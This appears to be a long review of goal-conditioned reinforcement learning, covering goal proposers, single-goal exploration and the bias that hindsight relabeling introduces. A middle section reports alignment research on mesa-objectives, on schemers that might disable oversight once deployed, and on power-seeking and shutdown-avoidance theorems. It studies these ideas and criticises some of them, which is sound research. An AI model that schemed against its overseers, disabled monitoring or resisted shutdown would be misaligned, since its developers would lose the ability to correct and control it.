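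In a simulated task, a robot arm practised lifting an object using camera images. With most methods, its pickup rate hardly rose after the first 100,000 steps. With Skew-Fit, a few early pickups led to more practice goals that showed the object in the air, and the rate climbed. RIG without Skew-Fit kept generating goals with the object in the same place.

Finally, a physical Sawyer arm practised on a real door using only camera images. Nobody rewarded it for opening the door or gave it goals during training. Every seven and a half minutes, the team tested it on five goal images and judged by eye whether the door had reached the right angle. With RIG alone, the arm began to open the door only after five hours. With Skew-Fit, it opened the door occasionally after three hours and almost always after five and a half, with a final success rate of about 95%.

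This is good evidence that an agent can acquire a useful skill by practising on its own goals. The range of goals was modest, though. The arm's hand moved within a 10 cm cube, and the door turned at most 45 degrees.

### Goals that are hard enough, or rare enough

*Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that chooses practice goals by difficulty. An agent gets no reward from a goal it never reaches, and it has little left to learn from one it always reaches. After each round, the program marks the goals that the agent reached between 10% and 90% of the time. It then uses them to train a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates goals and the other classifies them as inside or outside the marked group. The generated goals get harder as the agent improves, and the program keeps a few old goals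 in the practice set so that the agent doesn't forget how to reach them. According to the team, the exact limits hardly matter. But skill at one goal must bring at least occasional success at nearby goals, or none of the next goals will be of intermediate difficulty.

Relabeling lets an agent use any experience to learn about any goal. Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, reason that practice goals then matter only for the data they bring in, so they needn't resemble the goals the agent should eventually master. Their method, MEGA (Maximum Entropy Goal Achievement), samples 100 goals that the agent has achieved before, discards those it now seems unlikely to reach, and commands the one in the least visited region. When the agent gets there, it moves more randomly in the hope of finding something new. A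 variant, OMEGA, gradually switches to the user's goals once the agent starts to achieve similar ones.

Pitis and colleagues compared several rules for choosing goals and kept the rest of the training the same. In a maze with the target in the opposite corner, a rule modelled on RIG kept choosing goals near the start. One modelled on Skew-Fit spread its goals evenly over the explored area, but most of that area was away from the edge, so the edge advanced slowly. MEGA reached the far corner in about 2,000 episodes, while none of the older rules solved the maze within a million steps. MEGA and OMEGA also learned to stack two blocks and to lift a box to targets at least 20 cm in the air, a task that plain HER fails to learn.

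In a U-shaped maze for a four-legged robot, a rule that chooses goals of intermediate difficulty performed about as well as MEGA. Pitis and colleagues attribute the rule's success to the shape of their maze, which is in effect one long corridor. A similar rule had made little progress in the maze used by Pong and colleagues, so the ranking of these rules seems to depend a good deal on the layout.

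They also depend on what the experimenter measures. Reaching a distant corner quickly requires expanding the frontier of states the agent has reached, whereas an agent meant to serve any request must also be good at reaching states inside that frontier. *Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction between MEGA's aim and its own, which is to spread visits evenly over a set of desirable states.

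### Rare because impossible

Some rare states make bad goals. In the block-stacking task, MEGA's performance began to deteriorate after about five million steps because the agent had started to pursue goals off the edge of the table, which had no rim. Pitis and colleagues add that an agent that sets its own goals may come to set unsafe ones.

Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, tackle this by scoring each candidate goal g on rarity and reachability at once:

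SUN(g|s) = V(s,g) / n(g).

Here n(g) counts the agent's past visits to the neighbourhood of g. V(s,g) is an estimate between 0 and 1 that is higher the sooner the agent can get from its current state s to g. A nearby spot with V = 0.9 and 300 visits scores 0.003. A more distant one with V = 0.5 and 10 visits scores 0.05, so the agent goes there. A spot behind a locked door has V = 0 and scores 0, however few visits it has. Because V is learned and can be wrong, the agent drops a goal and picks another if V falls below its value when the agent chose that goal.

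In grid worlds with unreachable areas, agents chose unreachable goals about an eighth as often when the score included V as when it used rarity alone. Yang and colleagues report that, across 20 runs of each task, SUN's agents had visited 86% of the available space, averaged over the course of training, compared with 79% for AdaGoal, 74% for a version of DISCOVER and 40% for random behaviour. AdaGoal and DISCOVER are earlier methods that look for goals for which several value networks give different estimates. The full form of *DISCOVER* (2025) also considers how relevant a goal is to a target chosen by the user, but the comparison left this out.

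Yang and colleagues present MEGA and Skew-Fit as choosing goals by rarity alone. This is a little unfair to MEGA, which already discards goals that look out of reach. Their main experiments don't include either method, so the evidence for SUN's advantage over them is indirect. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also combines rarity with reachability, using estimated path costs, and behaves much like MEGA when those costs have no influence.

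Unlike RIG and Skew-Fit, SUN doesn't work with camera images, because it relies on counting visits and almost every image looks new. Like MEGA, it can only propose goals that the agent has already encountered.

### One hard goal instead of many

All of these rules assume that an agent reaches hard goals by way of easier ones. Matthews and colleagues mention a common view in the field that commanding diverse goals naturally encourages exploration. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) instead commanded the same hard goal in every episode, with no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals, and found that the agent explored better.

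The method is a small change to contrastive reinforcement learning, which estimates values by training two networks to identify future states. One network turns a state and action into a vector φ(s,a), the other turns a goal into a vector ψ(g), and the dot product φ(s,a)·ψ(g) measures how likely the action is to lead to the goal. Each training example pairs a stored step with several states, only one of which came later in the same episode, and the networks learn to give that state the highest score.

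The tests included putting a lid on a box, moving a block between bins, inserting a peg in a hole and getting through a spiral maze. A random policy never succeeded in 600,000 episodes of each robot task or 400,000 episodes of the maze. With the single hard goal, the first success came after an average, over five runs, of 3,197 episodes for the lid, 9,329 for the block, 15,895 for the peg and 11,724 for the maze.

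In the robot tasks, the arm picked up skills in a sensible order long before that, first learning to move its hand around, then to nudge the object, then to pick it up. Agents trained on goals that people had ordered from easy to hard did considerably worse on all four tasks.

The result seriously challenges the idea that exploration needs a goal proposer, but it is narrower than the title suggests and doesn't weaken the case for relabeling. Although the agent was commanded to pursue only one hard goal, its policy still trained on many achieved goals through relabeling. When the team restricted that training to the hard goal as well, performance fell.

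The result also depends heavily on the algorithm. With the same single goal, an ordinary off-policy method rarely or never succeeded, with or without HER, and a hand-made distance reward didn't fix this. Single-goal exploration also stopped working when one network that took state, action and goal together replaced the two vectors. The rival goals came from people, so the main experiments don't show how a proposer such as Skew-Fit or MEGA would have done with the same contrastive method.

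### Why a single goal might work

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach said they had expected the method to fail and couldn't explain why it worked. A year later, two of them helped explain its success in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

It assumes that, after training, φ(s,a) equals the average of ψ over the states likely to follow. The agent's score for an action, φ(s,a)·ψ(g), is then the average of ψ(s′)·ψ(g) over those future states s′, so the agent heads for states whose vectors resemble the goal's.

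At the start of training, the vectors for all states are nearly the same, so every state resembles the goal. The agent then learns to tell states apart. The part that all the vectors share doesn't help with this, so training shrinks it in the states the agent has visited, and those states come to resemble the goal less. Unvisited states still resemble the goal, so the agent heads for them next. If it reaches the goal, the states along the successful route come to resemble the goal more.

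Bastankhah and colleagues tested this with a simplified version, without neural networks, on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs. The states the agent visited most became the least goal-like before its first successes and the most goal-like afterwards. When the researchers replaced the vectors with a plain table of similarities, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience, so the compression into vectors seems essential.

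In a four-room maze, the researchers gave one patch of floor the goal's vector. The agent went there much more often, and frequently detoured through it even on its way to the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite vector, the agent avoided that room and found another route. These interventions are the strongest evidence for the explanation because they change the supposed cause directly, and the agent's behaviour changes as predicted.

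Under this explanation, commanding a single goal looks like another way to get coverage. Skew-Fit counts where the agent has been and commands goals it has visited less often. In the contrastive method, the changing vectors have a similar effect without an explicit count. Sampling practice goals uniformly can even hinder exploration. In the four-room maze, it failed to make frequently visited states less goal-like, and the agent explored less well.

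It is less clear how well the mechanism works without a real goal. When Liu, Tang and Eysenbach gave an agent an impossible goal in a maze, it seemed to head for the goal, got stuck and left much of the maze unexplored. But when Bastankhah and colleagues used a random vector that matched no real state as the goal in a four-room test, the agent eventually reached even the furthest room.

Commanding a single goal has also worked for teams of agents. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) used this approach for battles in the video game StarCraft II, with the defeat of all opponents as the goal. In four settings its method was the only one to win any battles, and in a fifth it won almost three times as often as the alternatives, which had the same yes-or-no signal. As in the earlier work, training still relied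 on goals the agents had achieved.

A proposer may therefore be unnecessary for a user with one hard goal. The single-goal experiments are weaker evidence about an agent that should be ready for any goal, because they measured success on the goal that the agent had pursued all along. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach also counted how many different positions the objects had been in, and the count levelled off as the agent got better at its goal. This saves effort if only that goal matters, but it leaves the remaining positions unpractised, whereas Skew-Fit keeps favouring rare states whatever the agent has mastered. However, Bastankhah and colleagues report that a simple change to how the agent selects actions lets the method reach a range of goals.

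## Three views of which goal governs the trained agent

Suppose a robot arm has practiced moving a mug around a table for weeks, on goals that its own training system generated, and can now put the mug almost anywhere. A user gives it a photograph of the mug in the far corner. There are three main views about how much the photograph determines where the arm will put the mug. The first is that the arm pursues the goal shown in the photograph. The second is that training gave the arm a goal of its own, which matched the photographs only during practice. The third is that the arm has no single goal, only habits that different situations trigger.

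### The command governs

The case for obedience starts from how relabeling assigns rewards. A step that leaves the mug in the middle of the table earns 0 when the goal is "middle" and −1 when the goal is "corner". A step that leaves it in the corner earns the reverse. Neither place is better until a goal is set, so the reward gives the agent no reason to favour a place for its own sake. An agent that practised 100 goals equally often and always went to the same spot would succeed 1% of the time.

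Skew-Fit's objective, the mutual information between goals and final states, adds the same pressure and penalises disobedience even to a single command. Suppose a robot hears four room names equally often and obeys three of them, but goes to the kitchen when it hears "cellar". It ends half its episodes in the kitchen and a quarter in each of the other two rooms it visits, so the entropy of its final states, H(S), is 1.5 bits. The command fully determines where it ends up, so H(S|G) is 0. The robot therefore scores 1.5 bits, where full obedience would score 2.

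The penalty shrinks if the command is rare. If "cellar" makes up 1% of the commands and the other names share the rest equally, full obedience scores about 1.65 bits and the disobedient robot about 1.58. The same fault lowers the score by about 0.065 bits instead of 0.5, so training gives the robot much less incentive to correct it. The objective doesn't apply at all to a command that never came up during practice. Coverage therefore matters for control as well as for skill.

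Pong and colleagues chose this objective so that a user could later give the agent goals. They point out that an agent rewarded only for novelty visits new states but soon forgets them, so a user can't send it back to one. Other methods teach an agent a varied set of skills, but the codes that select the skills have no meaning outside the agent. A user can't know what skill 7 does without trying it, but anyone can ask for an open door by giving the agent a photograph of one.

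On this view, whoever writes the goal controls the agent. A changeable goal therefore appeals to people who worry about AI systems acquiring the wrong one. In one family of proposals, a system first learns whatever concepts it can, by any method, and people then choose one of those concepts as its goal. Proponents hope this will be easier than instilling a concept by rewarding examples of it.

A well-known version is "Just Retarget the Search", from Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Wentworth assumes that the system contains a search process that can work towards different targets, and that its internal concepts match ones people use. Researchers would find the concept they want to target, such as "what the user intends", then find the search process and rewire it to aim at that concept. They would probably have to repeat this during training, before a half-formed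 search could settle on something else. Wentworth argues that this would eliminate the risk of a mismatch between the internal goal and the chosen one, because people would set the internal goal directly. The problem of choosing a good target would remain, and Wentworth doesn't consider the plan robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

Both assumptions are open to doubt. *The pointer resolution problem* raises the possibility that a system's concepts for the things people care about are very fuzzy. In the discussion below Wentworth's post, Rohin Shah doubts that the search will be separable from the rest of the system. A system that can perform 10^15 calculations can't compare 10^100 plans, so most of the work is generating the few plans it does compare, and the part that generates them may be tuned to the old goal. Another commenter gives the example of the chess program Stockfish.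 If someone told it to collect as many pawns as possible instead of winning, it could still search, but its shortcuts for recognising winning positions would be useless.

Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment, not the goal. Straight-line distance, for instance, helps find a path between any two points in a maze. People also switch goals all the time. One person's job included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas.

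Goal-conditioned agents avoid part of this difficulty. The goal is an input by design, so nobody has to find where it enters the agent, and the value function Q(s,a,g) amounts to a set of shortcuts for every goal. But the quality of those shortcuts depends on practice, so Stockfish's problem returns for goals unlike any the agent has practised.

A changeable goal also doesn't protect against a harmful user. A delivery robot that will take any parcel to any address will also deliver a bomb. *A rocket interpretability analogy* makes a similar point about research into the inner workings of AI, noting that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city.

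### Training leaves a goal of its own

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what people optimised a system to do from what the system itself optimises for. A designer chose a bottle cap's shape to keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself doesn't optimise for anything. A trained neural network may be like the cap, with a set of rules that happened to score well, or it may carry out its own search, comparing possible plans by some internal standard. Hubinger and colleagues call the second kind of network a mesa-optimizer, its standard the mesa-objective, and the reward used in training the base objective.

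They argue that the two objectives can differ because training selects a network for its score in the situations that came up, so any internal standard that scores well there can be the one it learns. After training, the network's actions depend on its weights and its input, not on the base objective. If two standards agreed throughout training but differ in a later situation, the one in the weights determines what the network does.

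Their example is an agent that earns a reward for reaching a door, in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent might head for either.

That agent had no command to follow, but even a command doesn't fully settle which goal governs an agent. Suppose the mug on the practice table was always red, and nothing else was. "Put the mug where the picture shows it" and "put the red thing where the picture shows red" then agree on every goal the arm practised, however evenly those goals covered the table. Suppose the table now holds a blue mug and a red stapler, and the arm is shown a photograph with the two in new places. The command doesn't determine which object the arm should move, or move first, because the two rules are different ways of interpreting it. To distinguish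 the rules, the arm would need to practise with mugs of other colours, not just more positions.

Hubinger and colleagues argued from theory rather than demonstration, and they expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Simple rules are enough to play a game like tic-tac-toe, and perhaps to push a mug. But the stapler problem doesn't depend on an internal search, because a set of reflexes that respond to red would also cause it.

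*The behavioral selection model* does not require a search. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, start from "cognitive patterns", meaning any computations inside an AI that influence its actions. One such pattern might make a robot reach for trash whenever trash is in view. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that produce rewarded actions. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions expected to lead to a certain result. The model predicts that motivations, including the one the developers intended, are most likely to survive if the behaviour they produce in training causes training to strengthen them.

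The main example is a coding agent whose reward combines the number of tests its code passes with a score from another model. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motivation that could earn the maximum:

- Fitness-seekers pursue the reward itself, or something closely tied to it, such as keeping their influence when the developers deploy the AI.
- Schemers pursue a long-term aim unrelated to the task. They earn reward because a deployed AI will be in a better position to achieve that aim.
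- Kludges combine many narrow motivations, such as passing the tests and flattering the user, which together earn a high reward in the situations that training includes.

If each worked perfectly, all three would behave identically in training, but they could behave very differently afterwards. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), gives the example of an AI that seeks long-term power and so may try to disable the systems that oversee it once it is deployed. A kludge tuned to the training tasks is unlikely to pursue such an unfamiliar strategy competently.

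If the reward has flaws, an agent that wants what the developers want won't earn the maximum reward. For example, it won't write wrong code to satisfy a faulty test, so it loses those points. Training could still produce such an agent, because real training rarely produces the behaviour with the highest possible reward.

The score alone therefore can't predict which motivation an AI will end up with. Mallen and Shlegeris list other influences. There are far more possible long-term aims than ways of wanting reward, which favours schemers, but narrow habits are quicker to act on, which favours kludges. Developers also test an AI and retrain it if they dislike the results. This removes many unwanted motivations, but it may spare those that lead the AI to pass the tests.

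The model's proponents acknowledge that it has limits. If training penalises an AI early for one trick, the AI may never try a subtler version that training would have rewarded, so the order of events can matter more than the final ranking of scores. The follow-up adds that the original model leaves out an AI's reflection on its own motivations, which might be the dominant influence.

Only part of this applies to the arm. Scheming requires some knowledge of training and deployment, which the arm doesn't have because its only input is a picture of a table. The general argument still applies because it assumes much less. Training can only act on differences that affect the score, and in the practice sessions with the red mug, going for the mug and going for a red thing earned the same score.

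### Habits without a single goal

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed shard theory as an account of human values. In their view, a value is a "shard", an influence on decisions that past rewards have built up and that certain contexts activate. In an example from CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), someone sees a friend smile, and the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* recounts another example, in which a baby who enjoys juice learns to grab the pouch, move around to find it, and work out where it might be.

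AI systems often learn by reinforcement too, so the same account might apply to them. The arm would then have a collection of habits. A photograph with the mug on the left sets off a push to the left. A mug close to the edge sets off a pull backwards, because episodes in which the mug fell went badly. The photograph strongly influences what the arm does, but it isn't the only influence. If a user asks for the mug at the very edge, the two habits conflict, and the result depends on which one past rewards strengthened more. On this view, it is a mistake to ask which of the two outcomes the arm is really pursuing.

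Mallen and Shlegeris give a reason to expect more unified motives. A bundle of narrow motives does badly in a new situation where it has no ready-made response. Each new training environment therefore strengthens motives that work everywhere, much as a language model learns general patterns because they help with more text than memorised passages do. They add that a bundle may be enough if training uses only a few kinds of reward.

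In goal-conditioned practice, the arm practises thousands of goals, which favours a general rule such as "bring the picture closer to the goal" over a separate habit for each position. But the same success measure scores all of them, so if that measure has a quirk, practice never penalises a rule that depends on it. The most likely result may be a general skill with a slightly wrong target, though that is a guess based on these two arguments.

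The dispute over whether the agent learns one goal or many habits is partly about how to describe it. Mallen and Shlegeris note that an observer can describe any AI as a collection of motives, with one motive for each action it takes in each context. Hubinger and colleagues similarly note that even a bottle cap can be described as having a single goal, because it perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Either kind of description is useful only if it is shorter than a list of everything the system does. It makes sense to speak of a governing goal if one rule predicts most of the arm's behaviour on a new table, but shard theory describes the arm better if an observer needs a dozen rules, each with its own trigger.

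### Four places where control can sit

The command is only one of four things that can steer the behaviour of an arm trained with a method like RIG. The others are the goal proposer, the success measure (in RIG, the distance between latents) and the weights, which store what the arm has learned.

When training ends, the proposer and the success measure stop operating, and only the command and the weights determine how the arm responds to what its camera shows. A success measure can still govern the arm, but only in that the weights now reproduce the behavior it scored highly, including behavior it scored highly by mistake.

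An example of such a mistake is easy to construct. Suppose the encoder turns each image into two numbers, the arm's position from 0 to 10 and the mug's position from 0 to 1. The arm gets the larger range because it takes up more of the picture. The user's photograph shows the arm at 2 and the mug at 1, so the goal latent is (2, 1).

| Final state | Latent | Distance to the goal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
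| Arm as in the photograph, mug not moved | (2, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| Mug as in the photograph, arm elsewhere | (6, 1) | 4 | −4 |

The first state earns the better reward, even though a user who cares about the mug would call it a complete failure and the second a success. An arm that can't easily match both its own pose and the mug's position in the photograph will learn to match its pose and leave the mug alone. The robots of Vélez García and colleagues had a similar problem when success meant reproducing an entire state.

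The arm is following the command as its training scored it, though to the user this looks like disobedience or lack of skill. The user could fix this by retaking the photograph with the arm where it would naturally finish after moving the mug, so that the command's two requirements no longer conflict. If instead the problem were that the proposer had hardly ever set goals in the far corner, a new photograph wouldn't help, and the arm would need more practice there.

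In RIG, the places are also not fully separate, because they all depend on the same autoencoder. If its latents left out the mug, the policy would have no information about the mug, the proposer would never deliberately vary the mug's position, and the arm would earn full reward wherever the mug was. The training curve could look excellent, and only a check that bypasses the autoencoder would reveal the fault. In their simulated tests, Pong and colleagues checked this way by measuring how far the actual objects were from their targets, a measurement the agent had no access to.

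### When most commands share a route

Even an obedient agent can show a tendency that nobody commanded. Suppose a robot enters a building where the left door leads to a storeroom and the right door leads to a hall, which opens onto a kitchen, an office and a laboratory. If users name the four rooms equally often, an obedient robot goes through the right door three times out of four. It goes left every time a user names the storeroom, but someone who watched only its first move might conclude that it likes the hall.

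Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove a general version of this. Their theorem concerns any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and ends in one of two sets of outcomes, A or B. Suppose that for every setting that favours A, there are n ways of rearranging it that favour B, and that no two of these rearrangements give the same result. Then among all the rearrangements of any setting,

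(number that favour B) ≥ n × (number that favour A).

The proof works by counting. Each setting that favours A is matched with n settings that favour B, and no two settings that favour A share a match. For the robot, the setting is the command, A is the storeroom and B is the other three rooms. Replacing "storeroom" with each of the other room names gives n = 3.

The paper's example uses the video game Pac-Man, in which the player either dies to a ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death has the highest value in two of them and a fruit in the other four, so an agent that chooses the highest value stays alive under twice as many assignments as it dies under. None of the assignments gives any value to survival itself. An earlier theorem covered only agents that choose optimally, but the paper's theorem also covers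 many that choose partly at random or learn by trial and error.

It doesn't cover a procedure that picks the ghost whatever the setting. An agent also has to be competent enough for the setting to make a difference. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the algorithm DQN can't learn to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards for items can direct it to the rooms beyond. Changing the rewards can send a better explorer there. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that more impressive algorithms are usually more retargetable in this sense.

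In the paper, people can retarget mainly the training process, by choosing a different reward and training again. They can retarget a goal-conditioned agent with only a new command. So if the hopeful view of its competence is right and commands govern it, it is exactly the kind of agent to which the theorem applies.

This matters for safety because some states are needed to reach almost any goal. A robot that is switched off can't reach the kitchen, the office or the laboratory, so staying on is useful for carrying out most commands. An agent that understood this and could act on it would have a reason to avoid shutdown that its user never intended.

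We can infer much less from the theorem about how likely this is, because it counts settings without weighting them by how often they occur. If nine users in ten name the storeroom, for example, the robot usually goes left. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that such theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, although the question is what will happen given their choices.

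The result also depends on whether one counts first moves or later outcomes. Suppose the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* will die unless it first climbs down the ladder. The game has five possible moves, so an agent that people can retarget towards any first move will choose one of the other four under most settings, and die. If people can retarget it towards any later outcome, it will climb down under most settings, because most outcomes require it to be alive.

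Keeping options open also falls far short of seizing power. The robot walks through the hall to the office and stops there, without locking the other doors or taking over the building. Thorstad points out that money would serve many of a person's aims, yet most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that an agent would pursue power despite almost any harm to others, and Thorstad finds that the theorems don't show this.

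If training leaves an agent with a goal of its own, the chance that it will avoid shutdown depends on how many of the goals training might produce favour doing so, not on how many commands do. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, note that earlier theorems about reward functions don't automatically apply to trained agents, which may not learn to optimise their reward. They prove that in one setting, where a trained agent meets a new situation and can choose whether to shut down, it is likely to avoid shutdown. This result has little bearing on the mug-moving arm until the arm can recognise an off switch and act to prevent its use.

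## Does relabeling mistake luck for skill?

Relabeling assumes that the goal doesn't affect how the world responds to an action. This is true of a commanded goal. But the program chooses a relabeled goal afterwards, because the agent reached it, so the choice carries information about how random events turned out.

Suppose a delivery robot often runs a red light on its way to the depot. Relabeling changes the goal of each trip to the place where the robot ended up, which is the depot if it gets across and the junction if a car hits it. In the relabeled records with the depot as their goal, running the light has therefore worked every time. *USHER* (Schramm, Deng and colleagues, 2022) calls this survivorship bias, and in its simulated traffic test a car trained with HER learned to run the red light. The car had overestimated its chance of getting across, which an observer could mistake for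 a taste for risk.

More data doesn't necessarily fix the problem. In *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, Blier and Ollivier (2021) add an action to an ordinary environment that sends the agent to a random state and leaves it stuck there. This is a poor way to reach any particular goal, but relabeling credits the action with reaching wherever the agent lands. Blier and Ollivier prove that if HER's estimates converge, they overrate this action for every goal. In their experiments, HER agents learned to choose it every time.

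### A gamble with one chance in ten

An agent has to reach a goal g. It can gamble on a single move that reaches g in 10 tries out of 100 and otherwise traps it permanently, or it can take a safe route that always reaches g in three steps. The reward is 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9. The gamble is worth 0.10. The safe route is worth 0.9² = 0.81 because its reward comes two steps later, and relabeling doesn't distort that value because the route never fails. The agent should therefore take the safe route.

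Suppose the replay buffer holds 100 tries at the gamble, all with g as the commanded goal, and the program adds four relabeled copies of each. The 10 lucky tries produce 40 copies with g as their goal, all of them successes. The 90 unlucky tries produce 360 copies with the trap as their goal, and these copies don't affect the estimate for g.

| Records used to estimate the gamble's value for g | Successes | Estimate | Choice |
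|---|---|---|---|
| 100 originals | 10 | 0.10 | Safe route |
| 40 relabeled copies | 40 | 1.00 | Gamble |
| 100 originals and 40 copies | 50 | 0.36 | Safe route |
| 10 originals and 40 copies | 41 | 0.82 | Gamble |

If the agent trains only on relabeled copies, the gamble looks certain to succeed, so the agent chooses it and ends up in the trap nine times out of ten. Including the originals restores the 90 failures and lowers the estimate to 50/140, or 0.36, so the agent correctly chooses the safe route. But the estimate is still more than three times too high. If the safe route took 11 steps, it would be worth about 0.35, and the agent would wrongly prefer the gamble. Using eight copies per try instead of four would raise the estimate to 0.50.

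The last row of the table shows what can happen when the agent practises many goals. Suppose it made the same 100 tries, but g was the commanded goal in only 10 of them, one of which succeeded. The data for g now include only nine failures, while all 10 lucky landings still produce their 40 copies. The estimate rises to 0.82, just high enough to beat the safe route. This counts against the hopeful view of competence, because practising more goals leaves fewer original failures to correct the estimate for each one.

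An inflated estimate doesn't always lead to a bad choice. With 100 original tries and four copies of each, a gamble that works 20% of the time would get an estimate of 0.56, so it would still rank above the 10% gamble. The inflation can mislead the agent when it compares a quick gamble with a slower, safe route.

### Correcting the odds

Schramm and colleagues work out how far relabeling distorts the odds. Let C(g|s′) be the chance that the program will pick g as the new goal once the agent has reached s′, and let C(g|s,a) be the same chance just after the agent has chosen action a in state s. Among the steps relabeled with g, the apparent probability of landing in s′ is then

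P(s′|s,a) · C(g|s′) / C(g|s,a),

where P(s′|s,a) is the true probability. In the example, C(g|s,a) is 0.1. For a lucky landing C(g|s′) is 1, so the formula multiplies the true 10% by 10 and gives 100%. For the trap C(g|s′) is 0, so the 90% becomes nothing.

Weighting each record by the inverse of this ratio cannot restore the falls into the trap, because none of them appear among the records relabeled with g. Schramm and colleagues therefore also pair some steps with random goals, which brings failures back into the data. Suppose half the records for g come from relabeling and half from random pairing. The gamble then succeeds in 55% of these records. Weighting each success by about 0.18 and each failure by 2 restores the true rates of 10% success and 90% failure. In practice, a neural network has to learn the probabilities used to compute the weights.

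In one simulation, a wheeled robot had to throw a ball to a target, with a 50% chance of wind that could blow the ball off course. USHER succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 55% for HER. The two did equally well on three Fetch tasks with no randomness, so the correction seems to do no harm where it isn't needed. Another task involved navigation with a shortcut that was sometimes blocked. When the shortcut was blocked, HER succeeded about half the time in simulation and USHER nearly always. On a physical robot, HER succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts and USHER in 6 of 10, which is too few attempts to tell whether one method is better.

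USHER needs about 2.5 times as many neural-network evaluations per update as HER. Its proof assumes that the agent can observe everything that affects what happens next, but the agent couldn't observe the wind. Very large or small weights make learning erratic, so Schramm and colleagues limit the weights' range. Performance was best with limits tight enough to leave some of the bias.

After each step, Blier and Ollivier's algorithm raises the estimate for the goal that the current state already satisfies, which involves no luck. It then passes values back from later states to earlier ones, using goals it picks independently of what happened. A fall into the trap therefore counts against the gamble as often as it should.

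Blier and Ollivier prove that these updates are unbiased even in random environments, and their agent learned successfully in the environment where the HER agent always chose to get stuck. But learning is noisier, because an independently chosen goal often has little to do with where the agent has been, so removing the bias this way also removes much of what makes relabeling useful. Their algorithm failed to learn the Fetch pushing task, at which HER succeeds.

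*Hindsight Policy Gradients* (Rauber et al., 2017) applies hindsight to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to make rewarded actions more likely. The method scores every episode against every goal, then multiplies each reward by the probability of the policy taking the same actions under that goal, divided by their probability under the commanded goal. A fall into the trap scores 0 for g but still counts in the average, so the estimated odds of reaching g are correct.

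The basic version of this estimate is provably unbiased, but it made learning unstable in early experiments. A more stable version is guaranteed only to become accurate as the data grow. The amount of computation rises with the number of goals the agent achieves in an episode, and using only a sample of those goals generally removes even this weaker guarantee. In a version of the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, an ordinary policy gradient ended up with better policies than the hindsight method limited to three achieved goals per episode. With smaller batches and all the achieved goals, the hindsight method did better.

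Blier and Ollivier say that this method has a bias similar to HER's. The proof by Rauber and colleagues contradicts this for the basic estimate, but the claim may be true of the version with sampled goals.

All these corrections address hindsight bias, which is easy to confuse with the bias of multi-step returns. To learn faster, some versions of HER add up several recorded rewards before using the value function to estimate the rest. But the agent may have taken the recorded actions in pursuit of another goal. If it took a good step towards g and then turned away, the sum makes the good step look bad. This bias doesn't depend on luck, and it disappears if the algorithm uses one reward at a time, whereas hindsight bias remains. *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Chen, 2023) studies the multi-step problem in deterministic environments, where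 each action in a given state has only one possible result, to exclude hindsight bias.

### Copying successes

The objection applies more strongly to agents that only imitate their relabeled episodes. HER also trains on the original failures. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) points out that pure imitation treats every episode as a positive example of reaching some goal and ignores what the agent failed to do.

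*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with three actions that appear equally often in the data. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 1 half the time, but its losses bring its average down to −2.5. The third never gives exactly 1. An agent that copies the episodes with a reward of 1 chooses the second action a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has. Paster and colleagues prove that such an agent can reliably achieve an outcome only if the outcome carries no information about the environment's random events.

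Their remedy is to sort episodes into groups that carry no information about luck, then train the agent to aim for a group's average score instead of a single episode's score. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, this raised performance from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048. The method requires several extra networks, one of which is trained to predict chance events from the grouping so that training can remove any information in the grouping that predicts them.

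Imitation works better when there is only one goal and the agent copies only the attempts that reached it. Suppose the agent from the earlier example tries the gamble and the safe route 50 times each. Five gambles succeed, and so do all 50 safe attempts. Because the failed gambles aren't copied, an agent that imitates the successes will gamble about 9% of the time, and about 1% after another round.

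*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that exact copying of this kind never lowers the success rate, though it may barely raise it. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the agent starts by choosing them equally often, one round raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that, even in random environments, repeated rounds lead to the best policy that uses only actions the agent was already trying. In Russo's example, the agent would need about 110 rounds to choose the better action 90% of the time.

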